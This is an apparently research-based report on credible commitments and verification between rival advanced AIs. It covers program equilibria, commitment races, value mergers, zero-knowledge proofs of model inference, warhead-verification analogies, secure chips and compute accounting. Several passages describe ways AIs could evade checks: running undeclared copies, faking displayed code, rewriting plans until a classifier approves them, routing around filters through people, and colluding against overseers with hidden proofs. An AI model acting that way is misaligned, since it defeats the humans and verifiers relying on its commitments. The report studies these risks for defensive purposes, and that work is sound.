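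They prove that this arrangement can support any achievable outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could get while being punished. Some of these outcomes waste no value, so an efficient equilibrium exists if programs of this kind are feasible. In a dispute where fighting only destroys value, that equilibrium is peaceful.

This could solve the earlier problem of an AI whose strength depends on a secret flaw in its rival's software. The rival could send in a program that confirms the flaw, reports only how it affects the bargain, and is then deleted. A human inspector would remember the flaw after leaving. But the rival would have to accept a settlement based on a weakness it had agreed not to repair, and the AI would have to be sure that nothing else had leaked.

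The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the players might still end up in a bad one. Its basic version also requires each side to recognise the exact program the other uses. DiGiovanni and Clifton give a second, less strict version based on Oesterheld's simulations. They acknowledge that current systems can't make commitments like these.

### Giving up an action

Some promises need much less access, because anyone can see from what happens whether a player has kept them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses such promises to find safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, without anyone having to predict exactly how the original game would have gone.

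The simplest case is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. It is a formal model similar to a no-first-strike promise. In the worked example, if both sides give up attacking, each side's payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.5. If only A gives it up, B attacks and A's payoff falls to 0.15, so the promise has to be mutual. In the assurance game from the start of this report, one side's promise is enough, because once A can't attack, B gets 4 by keeping the peace and only 3 by attacking.

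Finding a safe disarmament can be hard in large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Checking a particular proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Experts think this is easier than an NP-complete problem, but no known method is proven to be fast in every case.

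If players may give up only a few actions, finding a safe disarmament is no harder than checking one. This helps with a promise not to carry out a single, well-defined attack. But a real ban would have to cover many kinds of sabotage and intrusion, and choosing which to include could make finding a safe disarmament harder than checking one again.

The bigger difficulty is that these promises can be checked only after the fact. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest enforcing them through courts or the loss of reputation. A successful first strike might remove both penalties, so disarmament would need another one, such as a bond that the attacker couldn't recover.

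They also show how rivals could make a conflict less destructive without agreeing on who deserves what. Two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. They agree to write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out a prearranged plan for each combination:

| Choices revealed | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
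|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same reasons to choose each option as before. No result is worse for either country, and most are better. The −4 stands for an even chance of war or joint control. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for this case, but their own conversion rule gives −4.)

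If both players can prove what they would have done, they can also agree to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. For example, two AIs that could prove they were about to fight might instead draw lots, with each having the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on such improvements. In one of its examples, one AI demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor's values and another demands 80 percent. If they have no agreement, one of them sets off a doomsday device. An agreement prevents that, but both AIs still try to take over. The agenda also proposes surrogate goals, in which an AI adopts an extra goal that it doesn't value for its own sake, so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something important.

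All of these carry a risk, because making conflict less damaging narrows the bargaining range, and each side may then demand more. The agenda proposes that the AIs commit to bargaining as if conflict were still as damaging as before. Since that commitment is about how the AIs reason, each would again need to read the other's code to check it.

### Whether the code on display is the code that runs

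An AI could show its rival a peaceful program and then run a different one. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives an example in a version of its research agenda on AI conflict. Two robots exchange programs and then each press a button. Even if both programs output "cooperate", nothing guarantees that the robots will press the matching buttons.

The rival could ask to inspect the machine, or to have the program run on a server that both sides control. Cryptography might help prove which program ran. But an AI could keep other copies elsewhere, including one that stays switched off until a certain date. If it lets a rival copy its program, the rival can search the copy for weaknesses, which could increase the first-strike advantage that the inspection was meant to address.

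Partial access may not help at all. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their programs do without changing what their rivals see, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the original game. In the worked example, that outcome is war. Testing an AI from outside has this problem if the AI can tell a test from a real crisis. But in the paper's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, so partial access can still be useful if it reveals the behaviour that matters.

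Most advanced AI systems are also neural networks, whose weights are much easier to copy than to understand. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have a map of its connections. She thinks that superhuman systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read. They could then make credible promises that earlier systems couldn't, but the period before then would be dangerous. An AI could also set up a betrayal in its surroundings before the redesign, leaving no trace in its new mind.

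Leskelä considers several other ways for AI systems to make commitments, none of which is reliable in every setting:

| Method | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | Rivals inspect the AI's reasoning | The AI may be too complex, or may have prepared a betrayal elsewhere |
| Shared arbitrator | AIs jointly build a more capable system to judge whether promises are sincere | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
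| Network of trust | AIs that understand each other vouch for one another | It depends on trust that already exists |
| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the promise | It is inflexible and can misfire |
| Delegation | A representative with different incentives does the bargaining | The representative may be just as hard to read |
| Reputation | Cheating costs the AI future deals | An AI may behave well until the stakes are high enough |

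The last weakness is especially serious for a first strike, which could end all later deals.

### Language models reading each other's programs

Early attempts to make programs analyse each other went badly. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 programs written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had no descriptive class names or comments, and 84 percent of the time when nearly all their names were meaningless. Programs that made random choices were harder to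 predict.

That is impressive, but ten rounds against a harmless opponent is an easy test compared with predicting a first strike. The programs also weren't written to fool the models. An adversary would look for programs that the models get wrong, so the error rate could be much higher than 12 percent. Newer models would probably do better on the same test, but they could also write more deceptive programs.

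In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not do much better than those opponents.

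The two researchers then simulated what would happen if successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers replaced everyone else. So readable code sometimes protected cooperation, but the result depended on the game and on which type was common at the start.

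Glass replaced code with plain English. Each player wrote down a strategy, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money or take it all. The best of nine strategies was to share only with those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. A player gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing, so Glass's payoffs favoured cooperation more than a contest with a large first-strike advantage would.

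Two of the strategies that punished bad behaviour also punished each other. One refused to share with anyone who rewarded exploiters, including players that shared with everybody. The other protected those generous players by refusing to share with anyone who took from them. AIs that all oppose aggression could likewise fight over who deserves punishment.

Mechanisms other than readable programs can also get language models to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. The most effective remedies were contracts that paid players for cooperating and mediators that chose on their behalf. Each mediator published its full plan in advance, so it was much like a readable program run by someone both players trusted. Without that trusted party, the models would again have to check which program was really running.

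### The race to commit first

An AI that can make binding promises can also bind itself to a demand. In the earlier example of incompatible demands, war is worth 0.35 to each side, so if one side visibly commits to demanding 0.6, the other does better by accepting 0.4 than by fighting. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If verifying a commitment takes an hour, both may commit to incompatible demands before either can verify the other's, and then they have to fight.

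If neither side knows what the other will do, then in equilibrium each commits two-thirds of the time. War then happens 44 percent of the time, and each side expects a payoff of about 0.43. Both would do better with what the Effective Altruism Foundation calls careful commitments, in which each side commits to fight only if the other refuses a particular fair division, such as an equal split. But they would need the same idea of what is fair, or a more flexible procedure for settling it.

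Another apparent solution is to promise to withdraw a demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this could fail too, because the other side could exploit the promise by demanding more. An AI that expected this might keep its demand unconditional.

Anthony DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining for the Center on Long-Term Risk allows more gradual commitments. An AI might first rule out some strategies, or hand the decision to a successor, and choose its final program later. It might also deliberately stop listening, which gives a rival less reason to make an early demand, since a demand the AI never hears can't influence it. But if both sides stop listening, they may commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that advanced AIs will reach an equilibrium, so in his model even very capable agents could end up in a war that neither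 wanted.

Leskelä suggests that better ways to commit will help promises more than threats, because checking a complicated commitment may require the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to give it. Simple automatic weapons are an exception, because the target can easily understand the threat without cooperating.

### Merging into one successor

Two AIs could avoid having to rely on each other's promises by creating a successor that carries out their agreement, which the blogger Scott Alexander called a values handshake. The LessWrong forum's page on *value handshakes* quotes his example, in which an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. Fighting would use up resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist someone else. They could instead merge into an AI that holds both sets of values, weighted by each AI's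 strength, as described in an extract under *values handshakes*.

Weighting each AI's goal by its chance of winning a war may not make a merger acceptable to both. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 60 percent of the time, so the successor gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4. If a tonne of metal can make as many thumbtacks as paperclips, a successor that maximises the weighted total will make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would get nothing, so it would do better to fight unless war were very destructive. The agreement would have to divide the metal between the two goals, or give the thumbtack AI a 40 percent chance of getting all of it.

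Commenters on the LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* discuss whether such mergers are realistic. One proposes that the two AIs agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. Watching the construction makes it harder to pass off a fake program. The commenter also thinks the process could be designed so that any cheating would help the other side. One reply is that an AI might still cheat at the final shutdown. Transferring power in small steps would help, but the successor would eventually become stronger than either parent, and any hidden flaw in it would then be very hard to correct.

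Another participant had written that "Any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", because any source code could be fake and each would suspect the other of cheating. The supporter of merging replied that rational agents with correct decision theories would merge at once, since war would waste resources they could share. A third participant objected that this ignored secrets and the inability to make binding promises, which are Fearon's two main causes of war. The supporter answered that the AIs could agree to accept the result of a simulated war, and that an AI with a secret advantage could reveal it in return for a guaranteed larger share. The sceptics replied that an AI smart enough to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof.

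The case for merging assumes that reliable commitment is possible, which is the point in dispute. The case for inevitable war is also too strong, because peace doesn't always need trust. When the first-strike advantage is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from war, some divisions give neither side a reason to attack. Inspection matters most when the advantage is larger than those losses, which is also when a successful fake would do the most damage.

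A merger between AIs could be bad for everyone else. In *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), one speaker suggests that the powerful AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels behave almost as a single power because they have something like merged values. The speaker expects people in the real future to become "as irrelevant as the larger agents find convenient". Duclaux and colleagues have a more immediate concern, that if developers have AI systems check each other, the transparency that helps the systems cooperate could also help them collude against the developers.

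### Promises to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think that advanced AIs could use these methods with each other but not with us. They imagine a young AI promising its lab that, if allowed to become a superintelligence, it will use a significant share of the universe's resources for human benefit. Both have reason to agree to the deal, because a reckless competitor is two months away from building an AI that would destroy them.

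Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that the lab should refuse. The AI probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. It might be sincere now but wrong about what its more capable successor will do. Humans can't predict from examining the young AI how that successor will choose, so an AI that would keep the promise gains no advantage over one that wouldn't.

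Trusting an AI's promise is like buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. If sellers can tell that a buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, so the average quality of used cars tells that buyer very little. Asking the AI for tools to check its honesty doesn't help much, since a capable AI could design tools that miss its deception.

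This is a strong argument against giving up all power in return for a promise about the distant future. It is weaker against a no-first-strike agreement in which humans can still retaliate, or hold something the AI would lose by attacking. The AI would then have a practical reason to keep its word, but only until it became strong enough to ignore the penalty.

Humans may also be able to check some claims without understanding the AI making them. A proof checker such as Lean can be far simpler than the system that finds the proof, so people could trust the checker without trusting the AI. But they would still have to choose the right statement to check. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unpredictable world and strong enough to guarantee that its actions will be good for us. A narrower statement, such as that a particular program can't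 send commands to a power grid, may be much easier to prove, but proving it wouldn't rule out any other means of attack.

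## What zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot show about a promise not to attack

An AI that lets a rival read its code may expose its weaknesses. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have built such proofs for claims about large language models and have tested a physical version meant for nuclear warheads. A promise not to strike first is harder to prove because someone has to turn it into statements that a computer can check.

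### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

The standard example is a puzzle about a graph, which is a set of points with lines (edges) between some of them. A claims to have coloured every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find in a large graph. A wants to convince B that it has one without giving it away. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s that A can do this by repeating a short exchange:

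1. A swaps the three colours at random, so that every red point might become blue, for example. It then seals each point's colour in an envelope.
2. B picks an edge at random.
3. A opens the envelopes at the two ends of that edge, and B checks that the colours differ.

On a computer, the envelopes are replaced by cryptographic commitments, which are sealed digital records that fix a value now and let others check it later. A combines each colour with a long random number and publishes a short fingerprint of the two. B can't work out the colour from the fingerprint, and A can't find a different colour and number that give the same fingerprint. To open the record, A reveals the colour and the number, and B recomputes the fingerprint.

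If A has a valid colouring, B's check succeeds every time. If A doesn't, at least one edge joins two points of the same colour. On a graph with 100 edges, B picks such an edge with probability at least 0.01, so A can cheat undetected in each round with probability at most 0.99. The chance of passing 100 rounds this way could still be as high as 37 percent, but for 700 rounds it is below 0.1 percent. B learns nothing about the colouring, because A swaps the colours in every round, so B sees only two different colours in random order and could have made up a record that looked just the same.

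A can use this method to prove any claim that has a reasonably short, checkable proof in zero knowledge, because computer scientists can translate any such claim into a question about colouring some graph. But the method depends on the seals, because an AI that found a way to open a sealed record to a different value could pass B's check every time without having a colouring.

### Proving which model gave an answer

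A model's owner can commit to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. The owner can later prove that the model with that fingerprint gave a particular reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the weights, x the prompt, y the reply, and r the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. The owner must not be able to choose r, or it could keep trying until it got a reply it liked.

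To prove this, the owner writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and shows that it has values for every intermediate step that satisfy them all. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the checker avoids redoing the calculation. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the checker sends a random number in each round, and the owner's answer halves the remaining problem. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, the owner shows that every input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table. In practice the random numbers come from a fingerprint of the proof so far, so no live exchange is needed and anyone can check the proof later.

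AI chips normally work with rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly depending on the order in which they add numbers. That can change a word in the model's output, and then every word after it. Solberg therefore produces proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which is somewhat less accurate. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the whole-number version scored 81.8 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2 percent for the original, and its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the original's 13.7 percent of the time. A proof about one version shows nothing about the other, so the owner would have to use the whole-number version in practice.

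A weakness of testing is that a rival could spend months examining a model and then face a different one in a crisis. These proofs address that weakness, but they don't improve the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

### What the proofs cost

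Proving has become much faster, though it still takes far more computation than running the model. Xia and colleagues use zkLLM, a 2024 system, as one of their reference points. Two much larger demonstrations, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) describes FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

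| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token |
| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | 44 | 110 |
| Graphics memory | 40 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Other memory | Not given | Up to 188 GB | About 290 GB |
| Size of one proof | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check one proof | Not given | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
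| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors differed, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens. Its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation, compared with 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

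Proving every reply would take too much computation for an AI company, but the company could publish fingerprints of all its replies and let a rival choose which ones it must prove. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computation as running the model, proving a random 1 percent of replies adds 50 percent to the company's computation, and proving 0.1 percent adds 5 percent.

Neither of the newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, is ready for use between rivals. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would give away the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg points out that by default each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard, and a truncated reply still passes. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Pogorelec says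 they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A superintelligence trying to cheat would look for any difference between them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs much less computation. The owner commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a whole calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters. But each proof made with the faster method contains some of the model's weights, so a rival that asked for enough proofs could learn a lot about the model.

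Proofs about training are less advanced. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run on the same hardware would take about 250 years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. The proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of input, and that time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. However, a good score wouldn't show whether someone had also trained the model to attack on a certain date.

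### Checking a warhead without looking inside

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem. A state that promises to dismantle its warheads could hand over fakes, but an inspector who looked inside a real one would learn how to build it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design.

The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors, which count how many get through at each point. Before the test, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every total to the same number, say 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 650 to another, the owner preloads them with 700 and 350. Both then read 1,000 (apart from random variation), which reveals nothing about the design. If a fake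 lets only 500 neutrons through to the second detector, that detector reads 850.

The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the owner must prepare two sealed sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the warhead being tested and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the owner has prepared one set for the fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of using it on the reference warhead and seeing the mismatch. *ZKPs* (2020), which describes a version with photographic film, gives the same probability for a single test. A cheating owner would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts.

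Later experiments used stand-ins for real warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the neutron method with detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles. These detectors contain no electronics in which either side could hide a recorder. Neutrons alone may miss a fake made of the wrong isotopes (versions of an element with different atomic weights). *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) addressed this problem by using radiation that makes particular isotopes glow in a recognisable way. A foil containing secret amounts of the same isotopes masks how much of each is in the warhead.

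This is encouraging because it shows that rivals can check a dangerous object without learning its secrets. But the method needs a genuine warhead as a reference. Inspectors could take one from a deployed missile of their choice, since a state is unlikely to have put fakes on all its missiles. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to fingerprint a model while it was doing valuable work, because an owner would lose a lot by using a weak decoy for that work.

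Testing the warheads on a list does not show whether the list is complete. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes how states could track declared warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The scheme combines two fingerprint methods so that neither state has to rely on one that the other may have weakened. States could use it to prove that their declarations are consistent, but a warhead that a state never declared would not appear in them.

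### Turning the promise into provable statements

The promise "I will not strike first" covers the future and everything the AI controls, and its meaning depends on what counts as a strike. A zero-knowledge proof can deal only with narrower statements. For example, it might show that a declared system obeyed a fixed rule on a given set of inputs, such as never sending a command to a computer outside its owner's network.

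If the rival picks 3,000 inputs at random from the system's normal work and the system obeys the rule on all of them, the rival can be 95 percent confident that the system breaks the rule on fewer than 0.1 percent of such inputs. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the test would cost about $190 and take one processor just over three days.

That takes few resources, but the result is weak. A system that makes a million decisions a day could break the rule up to a thousand times a day and be within that limit. A crisis would look very different from normal work, and Payne's games showed how much a deadline can change a model's behaviour. Testing every input is impossible. One of the models Solberg tested has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs of 4,096 tokens has more than 21,000 digits.

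A small filter program between the AI and the outside world would be easier to check. It could block every command to an agreed list of addresses, such as those of power stations and the rival's datacentres. People could read a program that small, and might be able to prove that it blocks those addresses whatever the AI sends. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the filter had approved every message in a log without revealing the messages. But the AI could still get round the filter by persuading a person to act for it, or by sending a harmless-looking message to an accomplice.

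A harder statement to prove is that none of the work in a log was attack planning. There is no agreed formal definition of attack planning, and the same work can serve both attack and defence. An AI might search a common operating system for flaws to repair its own computers or to break into its rival's, and it might simulate a war to plan one or to avoid one.

The two sides could agree on a classifier, a program that sorts work into permitted and suspicious. The AI could then prove that the classifier had marked every entry in the log as permitted. But the proof would not show that the classifier was right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of a million entries a day, the two sides would have to settle a thousand false alarms daily, each about work that one of them wanted to keep secret. And if the AI had its own copy of the classifier, it could keep rewriting a plan until the classifier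 marked it as permitted.

All these proofs also go out of date. An AI could prove today that its declared system had obeyed the rules, and replace that system tomorrow. It would have to keep producing new proofs, and its rival would be exposed between proofs.

The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that a government, company or AI has no good reason to refuse a check that protects its secrets. Clifton made a similar point about proving strength, where the other side takes silence as a sign of weakness. The conclusion follows only if the check is safe and requires few resources. The essay says that zero-knowledge proofs are ready for data that is small, readable by an algorithm and already known to be authentic. The log of a superintelligence's work might meet none of these conditions, so refusing to prove things about it would not yet be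 strong evidence of bad intent.

### Copies that nobody declared

As with readable code, an AI could prove things about a peaceful program and then run a different one. In *Proof of Collusion*, a post about cooperation between AI systems, Nisan Stiennon suggests closing this gap with secure hardware, checks on what a computer loads when it starts, and audits of chip factories. These measures depend mostly on facts about machines and buildings, which a proof about software cannot establish on its own. Such a proof also cannot rule out a second copy of the AI on someone else's servers, or a weapon that it has already built.

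A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In the earlier example with a bond of 0.1, each side keeps the peace only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose A is 50 percent sure, and B then produces a valid proof that its declared system is peaceful. A peaceful B can always do this. A B that intends to attack can do it with probability h, perhaps because it has a hidden copy to plan the attack. After seeing the proof, A's confidence that B will keep the peace is

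0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5h) = 1 / (1 + h).

A's confidence after the proof is at least two-thirds only if h is 0.5 or less. If h is 0.9, meaning that nine out of ten would-be attackers could hide a copy, the proof raises A's confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. Solberg puts the chance of a false claim getting through any one step of Sable's main proof at about 1 in 10^31, so reducing it further would not help A. Anything that made copies harder to hide would raise A's confidence.

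Zero-knowledge proofs could also add to the danger of collusion that Duclaux and colleagues raised. *Proof of Collusion* describes how two AI systems could use these proofs to confirm a secret pact against their overseers. Because the proofs reveal nothing else, the overseers might not find out what the pact was.

### Signed records from secure chips

Hardware could also keep records for checking what an AI has done. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss putting a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This guarantee processor could record what the chip does and sign the records with a secret key. It could also block computations that break the agreed rules, which a mathematical proof can't do. This is a big advantage for a no-first-strike arrangement,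 because such an arrangement is about future behaviour.

The hardware approach would probably also be much cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security parts might raise the overhead from roughly 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost, whereas the proofs multiply the cost of computing by 40 or more. But both sides have to trust the hardware, because anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false records. Aarne and Petrie doubt that today's commercial security designs are good enough for rival states.

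The rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. A flaw that one side hid in its processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other side's. The rivals would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps two enclosures, one inside the other, with each side making one.

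Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test finished chips. Testing a random one in every thousand chips would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there were just one. Aarne and Petrie note that a large illegal training project would need many compromised chips, while one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Chip security is therefore better at preventing a secret training run than a secret copy of a model.

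Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That is optimistic for a device that must resist a hostile state, let alone a superintelligence that can look for flaws its designers missed.

### An AI inspector

Scher and Thiergart's catalogue also includes an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would examine one side's secrets and report only whether that side had kept the agreement. The earlier idea of a program that confirms a software flaw and is then deleted works the same way. An inspector could use judgment, so the rivals wouldn't need a formal definition of attack planning. It could ask why an AI was studying a power grid, compare the answer with the AI's other work, and decide whether the answer made sense.

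The rivals could combine the inspector with a zero-knowledge proof. They would agree on an inspector model and publish its fingerprint. The side under inspection would run that model on its own servers and prove that the agreed model had reached the verdict, so the rival wouldn't need to enter the building or see the data. This is already close to possible for an inspector about the size of the models in the latest demonstrations. But the proof wouldn't show that the inspector had seen the real data or judged it correctly.

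Repeated inspections could also leak secrets. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million. An agreement would therefore have to limit what the rival may ask.

The hardest part is finding an inspector that is capable and trustworthy enough. An inspector weaker than the AI it inspects could miss a disguised plan or accept a false explanation. One of equal strength might have its own goals, or might side with the other AI against the humans who relied on it. Scher and Thiergart think the approach would be very useful but depends on favourable progress in AI. Two AI systems of similar ability could perhaps build an inspector together, whereas humans would have to trust one they couldn't fully check.

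### Accounting for all the work in a data centre

A rival often wants to know what an AI has not done. A complete account of how the owner's computers were used can show this, if it leaves too little computing time for the forbidden work. A few honest records are not enough, because the forbidden work could be in the records that the owner left out. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its whole approach on compute accounting, arguing that AI computing is easier to account for without intrusive checks than electricity, which has many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which take up little space.

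Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the owner can prove what the chips did for 98 percent of that time, 144,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for, which is too few for a hidden training run that needs a million.

The rival can check a sample of the entries instead of all of them. The owner first commits to the full log, so that it can't change the log later, and the rival then picks entries at random for a proof or a rerun on computers that both sides trust. The table assumes that each entry covers one chip-hour and that a check always recognises a false entry. The amounts of forbidden work are illustrative.

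| Forbidden work | Chip-hours needed | Share of time that the account must cover | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 1,000,000 | More than 86% | About 20 |
| Small training run | 72,000 | More than 99% | About 300 |
| Planning an attack | 1,000 | More than 99.98% | About 21,600 |

The method works well for large training runs, but planning an attack might need only a capable model running on ten chips for a few days. Scher and Thiergart's favoured way to prevent secret training has the same weakness. They would link chips in groups of perhaps 128 and allow too little data in or out of each group to train a model across many groups. That would still be enough for text, including an attack plan and the commands to carry it out.

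Fairly strict conditions must therefore hold before a full account supports a claim about what was not done in a data centre. The inspectors must know about every chip in the building and how much work each can do. The records must be authentic, and the unexplained time must be less than the forbidden work would need. The rival must also be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work, which is realistic for large training runs but much less so for planning. The limits need regular revision, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result.

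Even so, a reliable account of training could make a first strike less likely. If an AI could show that it was not training a more powerful successor, its rivals would have less reason to launch the kind of preventive attack that Fearon's model predicts. The account would cover only known data centres, so the rivals would also need a way to find any others.

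## Detecting hidden preparations in time to respond

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every instance. How often it must catch cheating depends on how much a side gains by cheating and how much it loses if caught.

### How good monitoring must be

Suppose a side gets T if it cheats and its rival never finds out, C if it cooperates, and P if its rival catches it. If the rival detects cheating with probability q, cheating is worth (1 − q)T + qP on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

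q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With T = 10, C = 6 and P = 0, the chance of detection must be at least 40 percent to deter cheating. A harsher penalty can make up for weaker monitoring, so at P = −10 a 20 percent chance is enough. A larger prize requires stronger monitoring. If successful cheating were worth 100 and P were still 0, monitoring would have to catch at least 94 percent of cheats.

Slow detection also weakens deterrence. Suppose the two sides repeat the game without end, and each always notices cheating, but only after L periods. A cheat gets T in each of those periods and P in every later one. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ), compared with C/(1 − δ) for cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good if

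δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is again 0.4, so the discount factor must be at least 0.40 if detection takes one period, 0.83 if it takes five and 0.91 if it takes ten.

Both formulas assume that the victim can still impose the penalty. A successful first strike might make that impossible, so monitoring has to detect preparations for a strike early enough for the victim to respond. The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the moment when a response would come too late.

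Suppose monitoring finds a hidden project at an average rate of m times a month, and finding it is useful only in the project's first w months. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 40 percent when mw is about 0.51. If discovery any time in the first year is soon enough, monitoring can take almost two years on average to find a project and still deter it. If the limit is one week, the average must be under two weeks, and if the limit is one day, the average must be under two days.

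Checking for false alarms uses up some of this time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and monitoring catches 40 percent of real preparations but also raises an alarm for 5 percent of innocent rivals. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be real, so a side that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking an innocent rival. It could first ask for an explanation, inspect the suspicious site or demand a temporary shutdown, but each step takes time.

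### An agreement that gets harder to monitor

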